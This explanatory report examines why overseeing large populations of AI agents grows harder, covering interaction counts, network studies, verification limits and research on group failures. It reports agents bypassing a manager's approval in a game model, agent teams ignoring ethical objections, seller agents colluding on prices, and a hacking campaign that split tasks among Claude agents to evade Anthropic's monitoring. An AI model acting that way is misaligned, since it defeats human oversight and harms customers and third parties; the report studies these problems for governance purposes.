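# Why governance becomes harder as multi-agent systems grow

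## What does governing a population of AI agents involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions. For example, a program told to restock a warehouse is an agent if it looks up prices, writes to sellers, compares their replies and places an order, whereas a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, and the largest now contain many thousands of agents. Governing them, like governing any group of workers or traders, involves deciding what conduct is acceptable, detecting when an agent departs from it, tracing the fault to its source and correcting it. Having more agents to check is only part of the reason this work becomes harder as the population grows.

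### A firm and its purchasing agents

A furniture maker that buys timber, metal fittings and freight might give each kind of purchase to a separate agent. Each agent repeats a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, for that country's industry department, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. A large language model, the kind of AI that underlies chatbots, does the planning. Ordinary software turns the model's text into actions, such as sending an email or filing an order, and feeds the results back. Without anyone at the firm scripting the steps, the timber agent might ask four sawmills for quotes, write again to two that have not replied by noon, and order from the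 cheapest mill that can deliver by Friday.

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, so the furniture maker is the principal of all three agents. If a sawmill replies through its own sales agent, the sawmill is that agent's principal. The buying and selling agents then have partly conflicting goals, because the furniture maker wants a low price and the sawmill wants a high one.

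An interaction is any event in which one agent's output or action changes what another agent does. It can happen through messages, as when the timber agent mentions a competing offer and the sawmill's agent lowers its price. Agents can also interact without messages. Suppose the three purchasing agents share a monthly budget. If the timber agent spends most of it in the first week, the freight agent may have to book a slower haulier. Reid and colleagues likewise count any channel through which one agent affects another, including files that both read and write. When they consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that agents working for different people in the same organisation could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Few organisations had set out to connect their agents, so a firm can have a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

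Each running copy of an agent counts as a separate agent. If the furniture maker started fifty copies of its timber agent, one for each product line, each would have its own task and its own record of what it had done so far, and Reid and colleagues would count fifty agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training one model over millions of running copies. A firm that wants fifty human buyers has to recruit and train them, but it needs only computing power to run fifty timber agents. Each copy will also have any flaw that was in the original.

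### Four tasks

Governing a population of agents means setting standards for their conduct, finding breaches, tracing each breach to a cause and correcting it. For example, the furniture maker might want to deal fairly with its suppliers, which includes not revealing one supplier's confidential price to another.

It first has to turn that aim into norms. A norm is a rule of conduct that an agent can break and that someone can sanction it for breaking, for instance by withdrawing its permission to buy. If the payment software rejects every order above €10,000, that is a technical barrier rather than a norm, because no agent can place such an order and there is nothing to sanction. An instruction to keep quotes confidential is a norm, because an agent that has seen a quote can still repeat it. Most ethical standards are also norms, because they concern what an agent does with abilities it needs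 for its job.

Next, a monitor, which is a person or program that reviews agents' actions or messages, has to detect the breach. To do this, it needs records to exist, and it must be able to access and understand them. A leaked price might appear in an email as a plain number, or only as a remark that "others can do better than 410", which is much harder to recognize as a leak.

The next task after detection is attribution, which means tracing an outcome back to the agents, steps and principals that caused it. Suppose a sawmill complains that a rival knew its price. One copy of the timber agent had written the quote in a shared notes file, as instructed. Another copy read the file, also as instructed, and used the figure when bargaining with the rival. The firm can't tell what to change until it knows whether the fault lies with the copy that used the figure, the instruction to keep notes,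 or the employee who gave every copy access to them.

The last task is to correct the breach before the harm spreads, by stopping an agent, reversing what it did or rewriting its instructions. Timing matters more than it does with human buyers, because an agent can send a confidential price to forty sawmills within a minute, and the firm cannot make the price confidential again. Reid and colleagues observe that a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than a person can step in. They add that dismissal and legal liability, which restrain human employees, do not work on agents whose identities are transient.

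They divide the work a little differently, into four practices: attribution; authorisation, which ensures that every agent, including any started by another agent, acts with a mandate from a principal; oversight, which keeps activity visible to people who can interpret it and intervene; and evaluation, which establishes whether the agents and the whole system are fit for purpose, both before release and throughout their use. Oversight here includes both detection and correction. This division is sensible for a company that has to assign duties to its staff. Separating detection from correction has a different advantage, because a firm may detect a breach and still be too late to do anything about it.

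Loss of ethical control means that a stated ethical standard no longer shapes what the group does because one of these four tasks has failed. The furniture maker's norm might cover emails but not shared notes, so a leak through the notes breaks no written rule. The norm might be adequate, but the leaks go unnoticed. The firm might notice the leaks but be unable to trace them. Or it might trace them only after every sawmill in the region has the figures.

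Loss of ethical control occurs when breaches routinely go unseen, untraced or uncorrected, so one undetected leak does not qualify. It does not require agents that resist their principals or pursue aims of their own. It can occur even if every purchasing agent in the example is following its instructions and the firm can switch all of them off whenever it likes.

### Three settings

How much of this work a firm can do alone depends on who controls the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that applies to all the agents in an interaction.

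Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurer's internal pipeline for processing claims. The insurer sets each agent's goals and permissions, runs the systems through which the agents communicate, and can change any of these without asking anyone. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. The arrangement is still singular governance if the insurer rents the underlying model from an AI vendor, because Reid and colleagues regard the two companies as jointly deploying one agent.

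Governance is federated when several organisations share agreed rules. The standard case is a marketplace where many companies' agents trade under common terms. Each company still governs its own agents, but it cannot inspect or correct other companies' agents and trusts them only as far as it trusts the shared framework.

In an open setting, such as the public internet, agents deal with strangers and no common authority exists. An agent's principal may not know who runs the other agent, or whether anyone is accountable for it, so Reid and colleagues treat distrust as the sensible default. Participants may adopt voluntary standards, but nobody can make a newcomer follow them.

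A firm can easily mistake which governance setting it is in. The furniture maker is under singular governance when it has three purchasing agents and every sawmill has human sales staff. If one sawmill then replaces its sales clerk with an agent, the system includes an agent that the furniture maker does not control. The email address and the tone of the replies stay the same, so the firm may not find out for months. Reid and colleagues warn about this case, but their warning is a little awkward to reconcile with their statement that an organisation enters the federated or open setting by choosing to operate there, since the sawmill made the choice here.

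### How large the populations are

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as "relatively rare", and many existing groups worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. By late 2026, the largest groups were much bigger.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under a researcher's direction. Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them, according to Zhang, Peng and colleagues' *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). OpenAI used an even larger group for *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announced a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's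 *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents worked on it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Each of those teams had a single operator. Open platforms hold far more agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site whose users are all AI agents. Those agents had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, or roughly 125 contributions per agent.

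We can infer little about ordinary companies from these figures. The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly used agents to help their own staff or gave them narrow duties towards customers, often with only one agent active at a time. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside programming, where coding tools do start teams of worker agents. The very large teams under one operator also had an unusually convenient goal, a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line, whereas there is no such check for fair dealing with sawmills. Buyers and sellers are also lasting peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that stumble in such relationships, though they work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a defined request and a defined reply.

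### Three difficulties that grow with the population

People who say large agent systems are hard to govern may mean any of three things, and the difference affects what an overseer can do.

People who say governance becomes harder as multi-agent systems grow may mean that there are more possible interactions, or ways the agents could affect one another, whether or not they do. Their number rises faster than the number of agents. Two purchasing agents form one pair, while ten form forty-five. This matters most to anyone who has to write norms or test a system before knowing which agents will interact.

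Or they may mean the volume of actual interactions, the messages and changes to shared files that a monitor would have to review. Willison's (2026) blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which has the same title as the announcement, quotes OpenAI's count of the messages agents sent one another for that proof, which was 2.7 million in about 88 hours, or eight to nine every second. This volume can differ greatly from the number of possible pairs. Ten thousand agents form about fifty million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, the great majority of pairs never exchanged any. Two agents that negotiate all day form only one pair but can fill a very long log. Anthropic considers it plausible that agents will interact with one another more than people interact with people or with agents, and that this will happen before anyone understands what makes those interactions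 go well.

The remaining difficulty is group-level failure, a harm that arises from how agents interact and that nobody can find by examining any single agent. Suppose the furniture maker has promised not to make small suppliers dependent on it. A small sawmill offers good oak at a good price. One timber agent orders two per cent of the mill's yearly output and records in the shared notes that the mill is reliable. The other forty-nine read the note and each place an order of the same size. Each agent has behaved sensibly, but the mill now sells its entire output to the furniture maker. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no one can attribute to any individual member, and Anthropic raises the possibility that harmless quirks in single agents add up to results nobody wanted.

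This kind of harm can occur without a large number of possible or actual interactions. In the sawmill example, fifty orders and one note were enough. A monitor with time to read each order separately would have approved all fifty.

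## How fast does the number of possible interactions grow?

An overseer can count the possible interactions among agents by pairs, by larger groups or by the combined situation of the whole population, and the totals differ enormously. The furniture maker's fifty timber agents form 1,225 pairs but about 1.1 quadrillion larger groups.

### Pairs, groups and joint states

Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Ten agents form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If an overseer cares which agent influences which, the count is n(n − 1), because a timber agent misleading a freight agent is a different problem from the reverse.

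Any of the remaining n − 2 agents can join a pair to make a triple. The same three agents can be listed in six orders, so the number of triples is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. Ten agents form 120 triples.

Each agent is either in a group or out of it, so n agents give 2ⁿ possible selections. One of these is empty and n contain a single agent, which leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. Three agents, for example, can form 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 groups (three pairs and one triple).

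A joint state describes what every agent is doing at one moment. If each of n agents can be in s states, the population has sⁿ joint states. For example, if a timber agent is always waiting for a quote, bargaining or placing an order, ten such agents have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint states.

| Agents | Pairs | Triples | Groups of two or more | Joint states (3 per agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 | 59,049 |
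| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10⁴⁷⁷ |

A million agents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, or 500 billion.

### Quadratic and exponential growth

The number of possible pairs of agents grows quadratically, or roughly with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the agents gives about four times as many pairs. Writers on multi-agent systems often say that interactions grow exponentially, which is true of groups and joint states but not of pairs. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), for example, wrote in a blog post that the number of potential interactions "grows exponentially faster than the number of agents".

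*Five Fatal Assumptions* (2026), a paper on estimating the effort of AI projects, has a similar slip. It warns of a "combinatorial explosion" of routing paths when a supervising agent hands out work to ten others, and then uses N(N − 1) to measure how much testing the interactions need. Routing paths do grow that fast, since a task could pass once through each of ten agents in more than 3.6 million orders. But N(N − 1) counts directed pairs, which grow quadratically and number only 90 for ten agents.

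Adding one agent to a population of 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs, an increase of 0.2 per cent. It also doubles the number of groups, because every existing group now has a second version that includes the new agent, and triples the number of joint states in the table.

Computing power can keep up with the quadratic growth in pairs for a while. If testing one pair takes a minute, 1,000 machines can test every pair among 1,000 agents in a little over eight hours. For a million agents, the same machines would need about 950 years, which is impractical for most firms, though a much larger budget or a faster test would help. No budget is large enough to test every group that 100 agents can form, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests per second.

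### Which count matters for which task

When the furniture maker writes norms or tests its agents before release, which count matters depends on the harm it wants to prevent. Two copies of the timber agent were enough to leak the sawmill's price, so testing every pair could find that kind of problem if the tests included the right circumstances. Some harms occur only when three or more parts combine, and for those the number of groups matters. To prove that its agents will keep a norm whatever happens, the firm must cover every joint state.

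None of the formulas gives the workload of a monitor that reads messages as they arrive, since that depends on actual traffic.

Dividing the blame for even a single event can require an exponential number of comparisons. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) calculates a suspect's share by considering every subgroup of the other agents. For each subgroup, the method calculates whether the event would still have occurred if only those agents could influence it, and whether adding the suspect changes the result. The suspect's share is a weighted average of these differences. With 100 agents, each suspect has 2⁹⁹ subgroups of others, or about 6 × 10²⁹, so Alqithami estimates the shares from a small sample, for instance 32 subgroups per event. In simulations where a tenth of the agents were hostile, the estimate had an accuracy of 97 per cent for the top-ranked suspect.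 The tasks were simple, but the results show that an overseer who can accept an estimate can sometimes avoid the full calculation. The underlying record of events grew only in proportion to the number of agents and the length of the run.

Correction is usually the least affected. Switching off all n agents takes n actions. The work needed to undo one agent's actions is harder to bound, because it depends on how many other agents that agent had already reached.

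### Most possible interactions never happen

One objection to these counts is that agents, like people, deal with only a few of their possible partners. Suppose each agent has 20 partners. A population of 1,000 then has 1,000 × 20 / 2 = 10,000 links, and a population of a million has 10 million. The number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the share of possible pairs in use falls from 2 per cent to 0.002 per cent. On this view, an overseer's work grows no faster than the population.

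Researchers can test the objection on Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, because they can see who comments on whose posts. A comment counts as an interaction because the post prompted it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) mapped the replies from the site's first three and a half days. The 5,981 agents in the network used less than 0.2 per cent of the possible reply links. On average, each agent was linked to about 21 others, close to the 20 in the example.

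The average number of links per agent also stayed fairly steady as the site grew. In Holtz's network, the average agent had received replies from 11.7 others. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found 161,320 directed links among 17,417 agents in data collected on 2 February, or 9.3 each. By the time Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, gathered data on 39,924 users, the average was 14.4. If links had multiplied as fast as pairs, it would have been about 78. The three networks are not strictly comparable, since Sodano and colleagues linked every commenter to the author of the post, while the other two also counted replies to comments, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between 14 and 78. Hou and Ji also compared Moltbook with published human networks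 and found that it had about as many links as a human network of its size would have.

Larger groups are also sparse. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) treats the author and commenters of a thread within one hour as a group. It reports 49,519 such groups among 23,840 agents, whereas the number of possible groups has more than 7,000 digits. The average group had about ten members, but most groups consisted of a few central agents and many spectators who did not respond to one another. A group of ten has 45 pairs, but if nine agents comment on one post and ignore each other, only nine of those pairs interact. A site can therefore be full of group discussions while its links grow only linearly. The group sizes are somewhat uncertain because Lu and colleagues flagged two thirds of the agents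 as possible members of coordinated networks of accounts. Without the flagged accounts, the average group had between five and six members.

Other agent populations may be denser. Chopra argues in *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents* that human networks are sparse because people can maintain only about 150 meaningful relationships, and that agents have no such limit and could coordinate with thousands of others at once. This has not happened on Moltbook, but its agents had little reason to seek partners. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) followed the site until the end of July 2026 and found that three quarters of its 183,565 users had never written a comment. Exchanges mostly ran one way, from one agent to many others that did not answer.

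Agents working on a shared task behave differently. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of coding agents worked on small programming tasks. In one task, the researchers divided a specification among the agents without telling them who held which part. Nearly every agent then messaged nearly every other, and the number of messages at first rose almost with the square of the team's size. Much of that growth came from agents introducing themselves early in each run. In another task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps in a chain and only had to agree with its neighbours on how their work fitted together. With sixteen agents on the longest chain, agents had an average of only 0.28 direct messaging partners out of a possible fifteen.

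So the objection holds only for some kinds of work, at least in small teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that the total number of reasoning turns grew with the number of agents raised to the power 1.724. Doubling a team therefore multiplied the turns by about 3.3, compared with two under linear growth and four under quadratic growth. Nobody has published a comparable curve for thousands of agents that must cooperate to finish a job.

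### Why sparse contact does not settle the matter

Even when links are few, an overseer does not know in advance which ones will form. Suppose 1,000 agents will eventually form 10,000 links. If the overseer tests 10,000 random pairs beforehand, the tests will cover about 200 of those links. Covering all of them requires testing all 499,500 possible pairs, unless the overseer restricts which agents may contact each other, for instance by dividing them into teams.

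An overseer may be able to do better than guess at random, because contact is very uneven. Hou and Ji found that a tenth of Moltbook's agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and Sodano and colleagues identified a densely connected core of 343 users, less than 1 per cent of the population. An overseer who knew these agents in advance could test them first. But Sodano and colleagues found the core by pooling data over the whole period, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which built a separate network for each day, found no stable set of central agents. In *MoltGraph* (2026), Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu looked for episodes in which several agents acted on the same post or comment at nearly the same time. More than 98 per cent of these lasted less than a day, so many contacts end before an overseer can map them.

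Trouble can also spread widely when agents have few links. More than 97 per cent of the agents in Holtz's network belonged to a single connected cluster, and the shortest route between two of them had about three links on average. That calculation ignores the direction of links, so it overstates how easily agents can reach one another. When Sodano and colleagues required a route in both directions, the largest cluster fell from 99.9 per cent of users to a third, although a false claim or a harmful instruction can spread without a return route.

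Shared channels are a bigger problem for the objection. If 1,000 agents read and write the same file, there are only 1,000 connections between agents and the file, but the two agents in any of the 499,500 possible pairs can affect each other through it. Moltbook, for example, has both direct comments and public boards, and Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, built a network from each. In the comment network, 14,067 accounts had 108,512 links, which is about 15 partners each and 0.1 per cent of the possible pairs. The board network linked any two accounts that had posted on the same board, which gave 10,191 accounts about 32 million links, or 62 per cent of the possible pairs. Most of these links came from one general board.

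Posting on the same board shows only that one account could easily have read the other, while a comment shows that it probably did. The larger figure is the relevant one for an overseer working in advance, because any of those 32 million pairs could have interacted without opening a new channel.

Developers often choose shared channels because they save effort. On the coding task with the divided specification, Destefanis and Aste found that teams of eight agents generated about 42 per cent less text when made to coordinate through files. One agent could write a file once and the others could read it whenever they needed it. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further, for training organisations of up to nine agents. The agents share a message board, a workspace and an archive, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work. In a team of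 nine, all 36 pairs therefore have a channel between them from the start, whichever agents choose to message each other.

A shared channel gives the overseer one place to look, but it may still be hard to tell which agents influenced which, since reading a file can leave less trace than sending a message. Destefanis and Aste logged each file that agents opened with their standard tools but missed files the agents opened through operating system commands.

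### Can anyone prove in advance that the group is safe?

A proof might cover every case when testing cannot. Engineers already use an automatic method called model checking to prove that a system never breaks a stated rule. They describe the system's possible states and the steps between them, and a program then checks every state the system can reach. The program either confirms that the rule holds in all of them or produces a sequence of steps that ends in a violation.

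The number of joint states, sⁿ, rises so quickly that specialists call the problem a state explosion. Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, writes in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality* that the explosion is impossible to avoid in the worst case. In practice, engineers can often avoid it with searches that treat huge numbers of similar states together, and they have checked hardware and communication protocols with astronomical numbers of states. A large number in the last column of the table therefore doesn't by itself rule out a proof.

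Agents built on language models pose a harder problem because s, the number of states each agent can be in, is enormous. In *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem*, Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) describe model checking as suited to systems that have finitely many states or that engineers can simplify to a finite version. A timber agent's next action depends on all the text in front of it. If that text were only 100 words long and drew on a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities for one agent. Grouping them into "waiting", "bargaining" and "ordering" makes the problem manageable but discards the wording, which is where an agent would leak a price.

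A firm that keeps adding agents would also want a proof that covers every population size, so that it doesn't need a new proof for each added agent. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can provide this in general, even when the system has finitely many states at each size. The reason is that no algorithm can solve Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to decide, for every computer program, whether the program ever stops. For any given program, one can design a series of systems that imitate it, with larger systems following it for more steps. The program runs forever exactly when no system in the series reaches a state marked "stopped". An algorithm that could check a rule for all sizes at once would therefore solve the halting problem.

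Despite this result, proofs are still possible for particular kinds of system. Many of them rely on a cutoff, a population size at which checking the rule settles the question for every larger population. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes a classic case found by Emerson and Namjoshi, in which identical processes are arranged in a ring and pass a token to their neighbours. If the cutoff for a rule is two, checking a ring of two processes also settles whether the rule holds for a ring of two million.

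Some systems in which processes share a limited resource also have a cutoff. According to *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards* (2014), if all processes have equal priority, the cutoff equals the number of resources plus the number of processes that the rule mentions. Suppose the furniture maker has three payment accounts and wants to ensure that no two agents use the same one at once. If the software that controls access fits this description, checking it with five agents is enough.

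Such results may not hold if the system changes, or if the rule changes even slightly. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) notes that researchers have to tailor most cutoff methods to a particular class of system. For token-passing systems, *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) establishes cutoffs for a large family of rules that mention a fixed number of processes, but proves that the problem can become undecidable when that number can vary.

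A cutoff may also be too large to use. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which a process can reach a certain state only if the system has at least sixteen processes. Someone who checked every size up to fifteen would never see that state and might reasonably stop there. For systems in which one process can broadcast to all the others, the cutoff can grow faster than a tower of exponentials of any fixed height, so the check can be impossible to run in practice even though a cutoff exists.

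These methods are still useful for the ordinary software around the agents. The furniture maker could assume that its agents might send any request, in any order, and prove that the payment software never approves more than the monthly budget. Such a proof would hold for any number of agents because it doesn't depend on what the agents do. It would not extend to the norm against revealing a supplier's price, because the agents have to write freely to bargain, and whether a sentence gives away a price depends on what it means to the sawmill that reads it.

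## Can agents that behave well alone behave badly as a group?

If a firm can't test every group, testing each agent once can show that the whole population is safe, but only for compositional properties. A property is compositional if a group is certain to have it whenever every member has it. For example, if no purchasing agent ever places an order above €10,000, the group never places one either. The furniture maker's promise not to make small suppliers dependent on it is not compositional, since fifty agents together broke it by placing orders that were each harmless.

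### Harmless parts and harmful combinations

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that agents that are each safe can be unsafe together, if "safe" means unable to reach a forbidden capability. A capability here is anything an agent can do or find out, and a rule lists capabilities that produce a new one when all of them are present. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules until they add nothing new never produces a forbidden capability.

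The proof needs only three capabilities, A, B and F, and one rule, that A and B together produce F. F is forbidden. An agent with only A or only B cannot apply the rule, so it is safe alone. Together, an agent with A and an agent with B can reach F.

Engineers often map dependencies by drawing an arrow from one capability to another when the first is enough to produce the second. Such a map cannot show the danger when capabilities A and B together produce a harmful capability F, because neither is enough for F alone. If every capability depended on only one other, any capability a group could reach could also be reached by one of its members alone, and safe agents would always form a safe group. An engineer can add a point to the map that stands for "A and B together", but must already know that the combination matters.

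In this smallest case, testing the two agents together would reveal the problem. When the problem depends on three pieces of information, even testing every pair can miss it. Suppose the furniture maker promises anonymity to sawmill workers who report unsafe machinery. It buys from forty mills, each with twelve saw operators, one of whom is on duty each day. One agent knows which mill a complaint concerns, another knows the date of the incident, and a third holds the mills' staff rosters to schedule deliveries. The mill and the roster narrow the search to twelve people, the date and the rosters narrow it to forty, and the mill and the date give no names. All three together identify the worker. A test of whether agents can name the worker would therefore reveal the problem only if it covered all three agents together.

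Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. The proof shows that safe agents can form unsafe combinations, but not how common those combinations are. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs in which agents used several tools, and found that 42.6 per cent involved a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, such as needing a flight and a hotel booking before issuing an itinerary, so the figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

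In at least one serious real case, a hacking group had Claude divide the work of an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and give them to other Claude agents, which got the work past Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025, and Anderson describes it in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The hackers did this deliberately, but the agents in the sawmill example might identify the worker unintentionally, just by sharing their notes.

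### Could one check replace all the others?

Under Spera's definition, taking capabilities away from a safe set never makes it unsafe, so if the pooled capabilities of the whole population are safe, those of every subgroup are too. For 100 agents, one check could replace checks on about 1.27 × 10³⁰ groups. The check would also be fast, because the work grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the list of capabilities and rules.

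A large population will almost always fail this check. Suppose a forbidden result requires three capabilities, and each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of holding any one of them. The chance that n agents hold all three between them is (1 − 0.99ⁿ)³, which is about 0.1 per cent for 10 agents, 25 per cent for 100 and more than 99.9 per cent for 1,000. With many forbidden results, the check would raise an alarm at even smaller population sizes.

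Such an alarm shows that the agents could produce the forbidden result if they pooled everything, but not whether the relevant agents will ever interact. In the population of 1,000, about ten agents would hold each capability, so roughly 1,000 of the more than 166 million possible trios would be dangerous. The check is more useful for a small team with narrow permissions, but even there it can find only dangers for which someone has written down the rule.

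### Agents that accept correction alone

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) models an agent that is unsure whether its action would do good or harm. The agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If the person judges well, waiting is the best choice, because the person will allow a good action and stop a harmful one. If the person often makes mistakes, an agent that is confident enough in its own judgement will prefer to act without waiting.

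Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that would each wait for approval when alone may not wait when together. In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager who sometimes errs can approve or stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, in arbitrary units. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the result is a weighted average of the two.

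When the other campaign is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. But if the other agent launches, an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. The agent with the smaller budget share then expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching, while the agent with the larger share expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching. The only stable outcome, in which neither agent could do better by changing its own choice, is that both launch without approval. Neither agent objects to oversight itself, but each bypasses the manager to prevent a decision it considers worse.

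Corrigibility does carry over to the group if the joint effect of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate effects. Each agent's action then adds the same amount whatever the others do, so the others don't affect its choice to act or wait. This is true for any number of agents, but a small departure from the sum can break it. In one example, an agent waits if it expects its action to add no more than 0.50. It waits when it expects to add 0.40, but if acting together with another agent brings an extra 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 and it no longer waits.

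Agrawal and colleagues also describe two countries whose cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. Each agent receives 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. Waiting is stable, but so is acting, because an agent that expects the other to act gets only 2 by waiting. The outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do. Communication, which the model leaves out, might help them settle on waiting.

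These results are about two idealised agents that choose at the same time. In the advertising example, each agent also starts with only a slight preference for waiting. If they expected 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 0.48 and −0.48, the paper's formula implies that each would wait even if the other launched. A language model's willingness to accept correction comes from its training, so it may not follow this calculation. But a firm that has tested whether each agent accepts correction on its own would still need to test them together.

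### The same model alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model on the same tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main results concern its model Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a consulting proposal on a business problem taken from a US federal agency's action against a company. In one task, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. This was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had pursued higher profits through discriminatory lending. In each team, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The other two tasks involved software. One was a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting false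 stories. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Another language model graded the proposals for business value and, on a scale from 1 to 7, for ethics. The ethics criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes and uses to train Claude. Teams did better on business value, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics.

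Refusals explain only about 22 per cent of that gap. A single agent sometimes declined to write the proposal, which earned it a perfect ethics score. Teams declined less often, because agents that were willing to continue stopped emailing those that refused. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a request to expand a social media business, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41.

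The grading model might have been rewarding cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. These raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, and their scores agreed only moderately with the model's, but both sets of scores were much higher for single agents than for teams.

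The transcripts help explain this. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and ethical limits that nobody wrote into a piece tended to disappear. Agents that made financial projections or searched the web did their part without considering ethics, while an agent working alone could see the whole problem. Some agents with broader roles did object, but the others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. Review didn't reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised false stories, and a second agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced one itself.

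Shen and colleagues sampled 90 team designs with 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat teams and teams arranged around a hub. The gap did not depend strongly on the design, so a firm can't expect to close it just by reorganising its agents.

The choice of model mattered much more. Replacing Opus 4.1 (August 2025) with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reduced the ethics gap from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. The gap stayed at 0.14 in the news task because the newer model made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, had no general gap, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly.

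All five models were more than a year old by December 2026. The study is good evidence that a team can behave worse than the same model does alone, but the results for Opus 4.5 make it a poor guide to how large the difference is in current systems.

### Prices, queues and contradictory orders

The agents in those teams shared a goal. Anthropic has also tested agents with separate goals, including groups of three to eight sellers that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push their prices down towards cost. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even when they couldn't send messages, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

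A monitor that reads messages could catch the sellers with a private channel, but those without one left no messages to read. Honest sellers also routinely match competitors' prices, so a monitor that examined one seller would find nothing unusual. The harm to customers is visible only when someone compares price with cost across the whole market.

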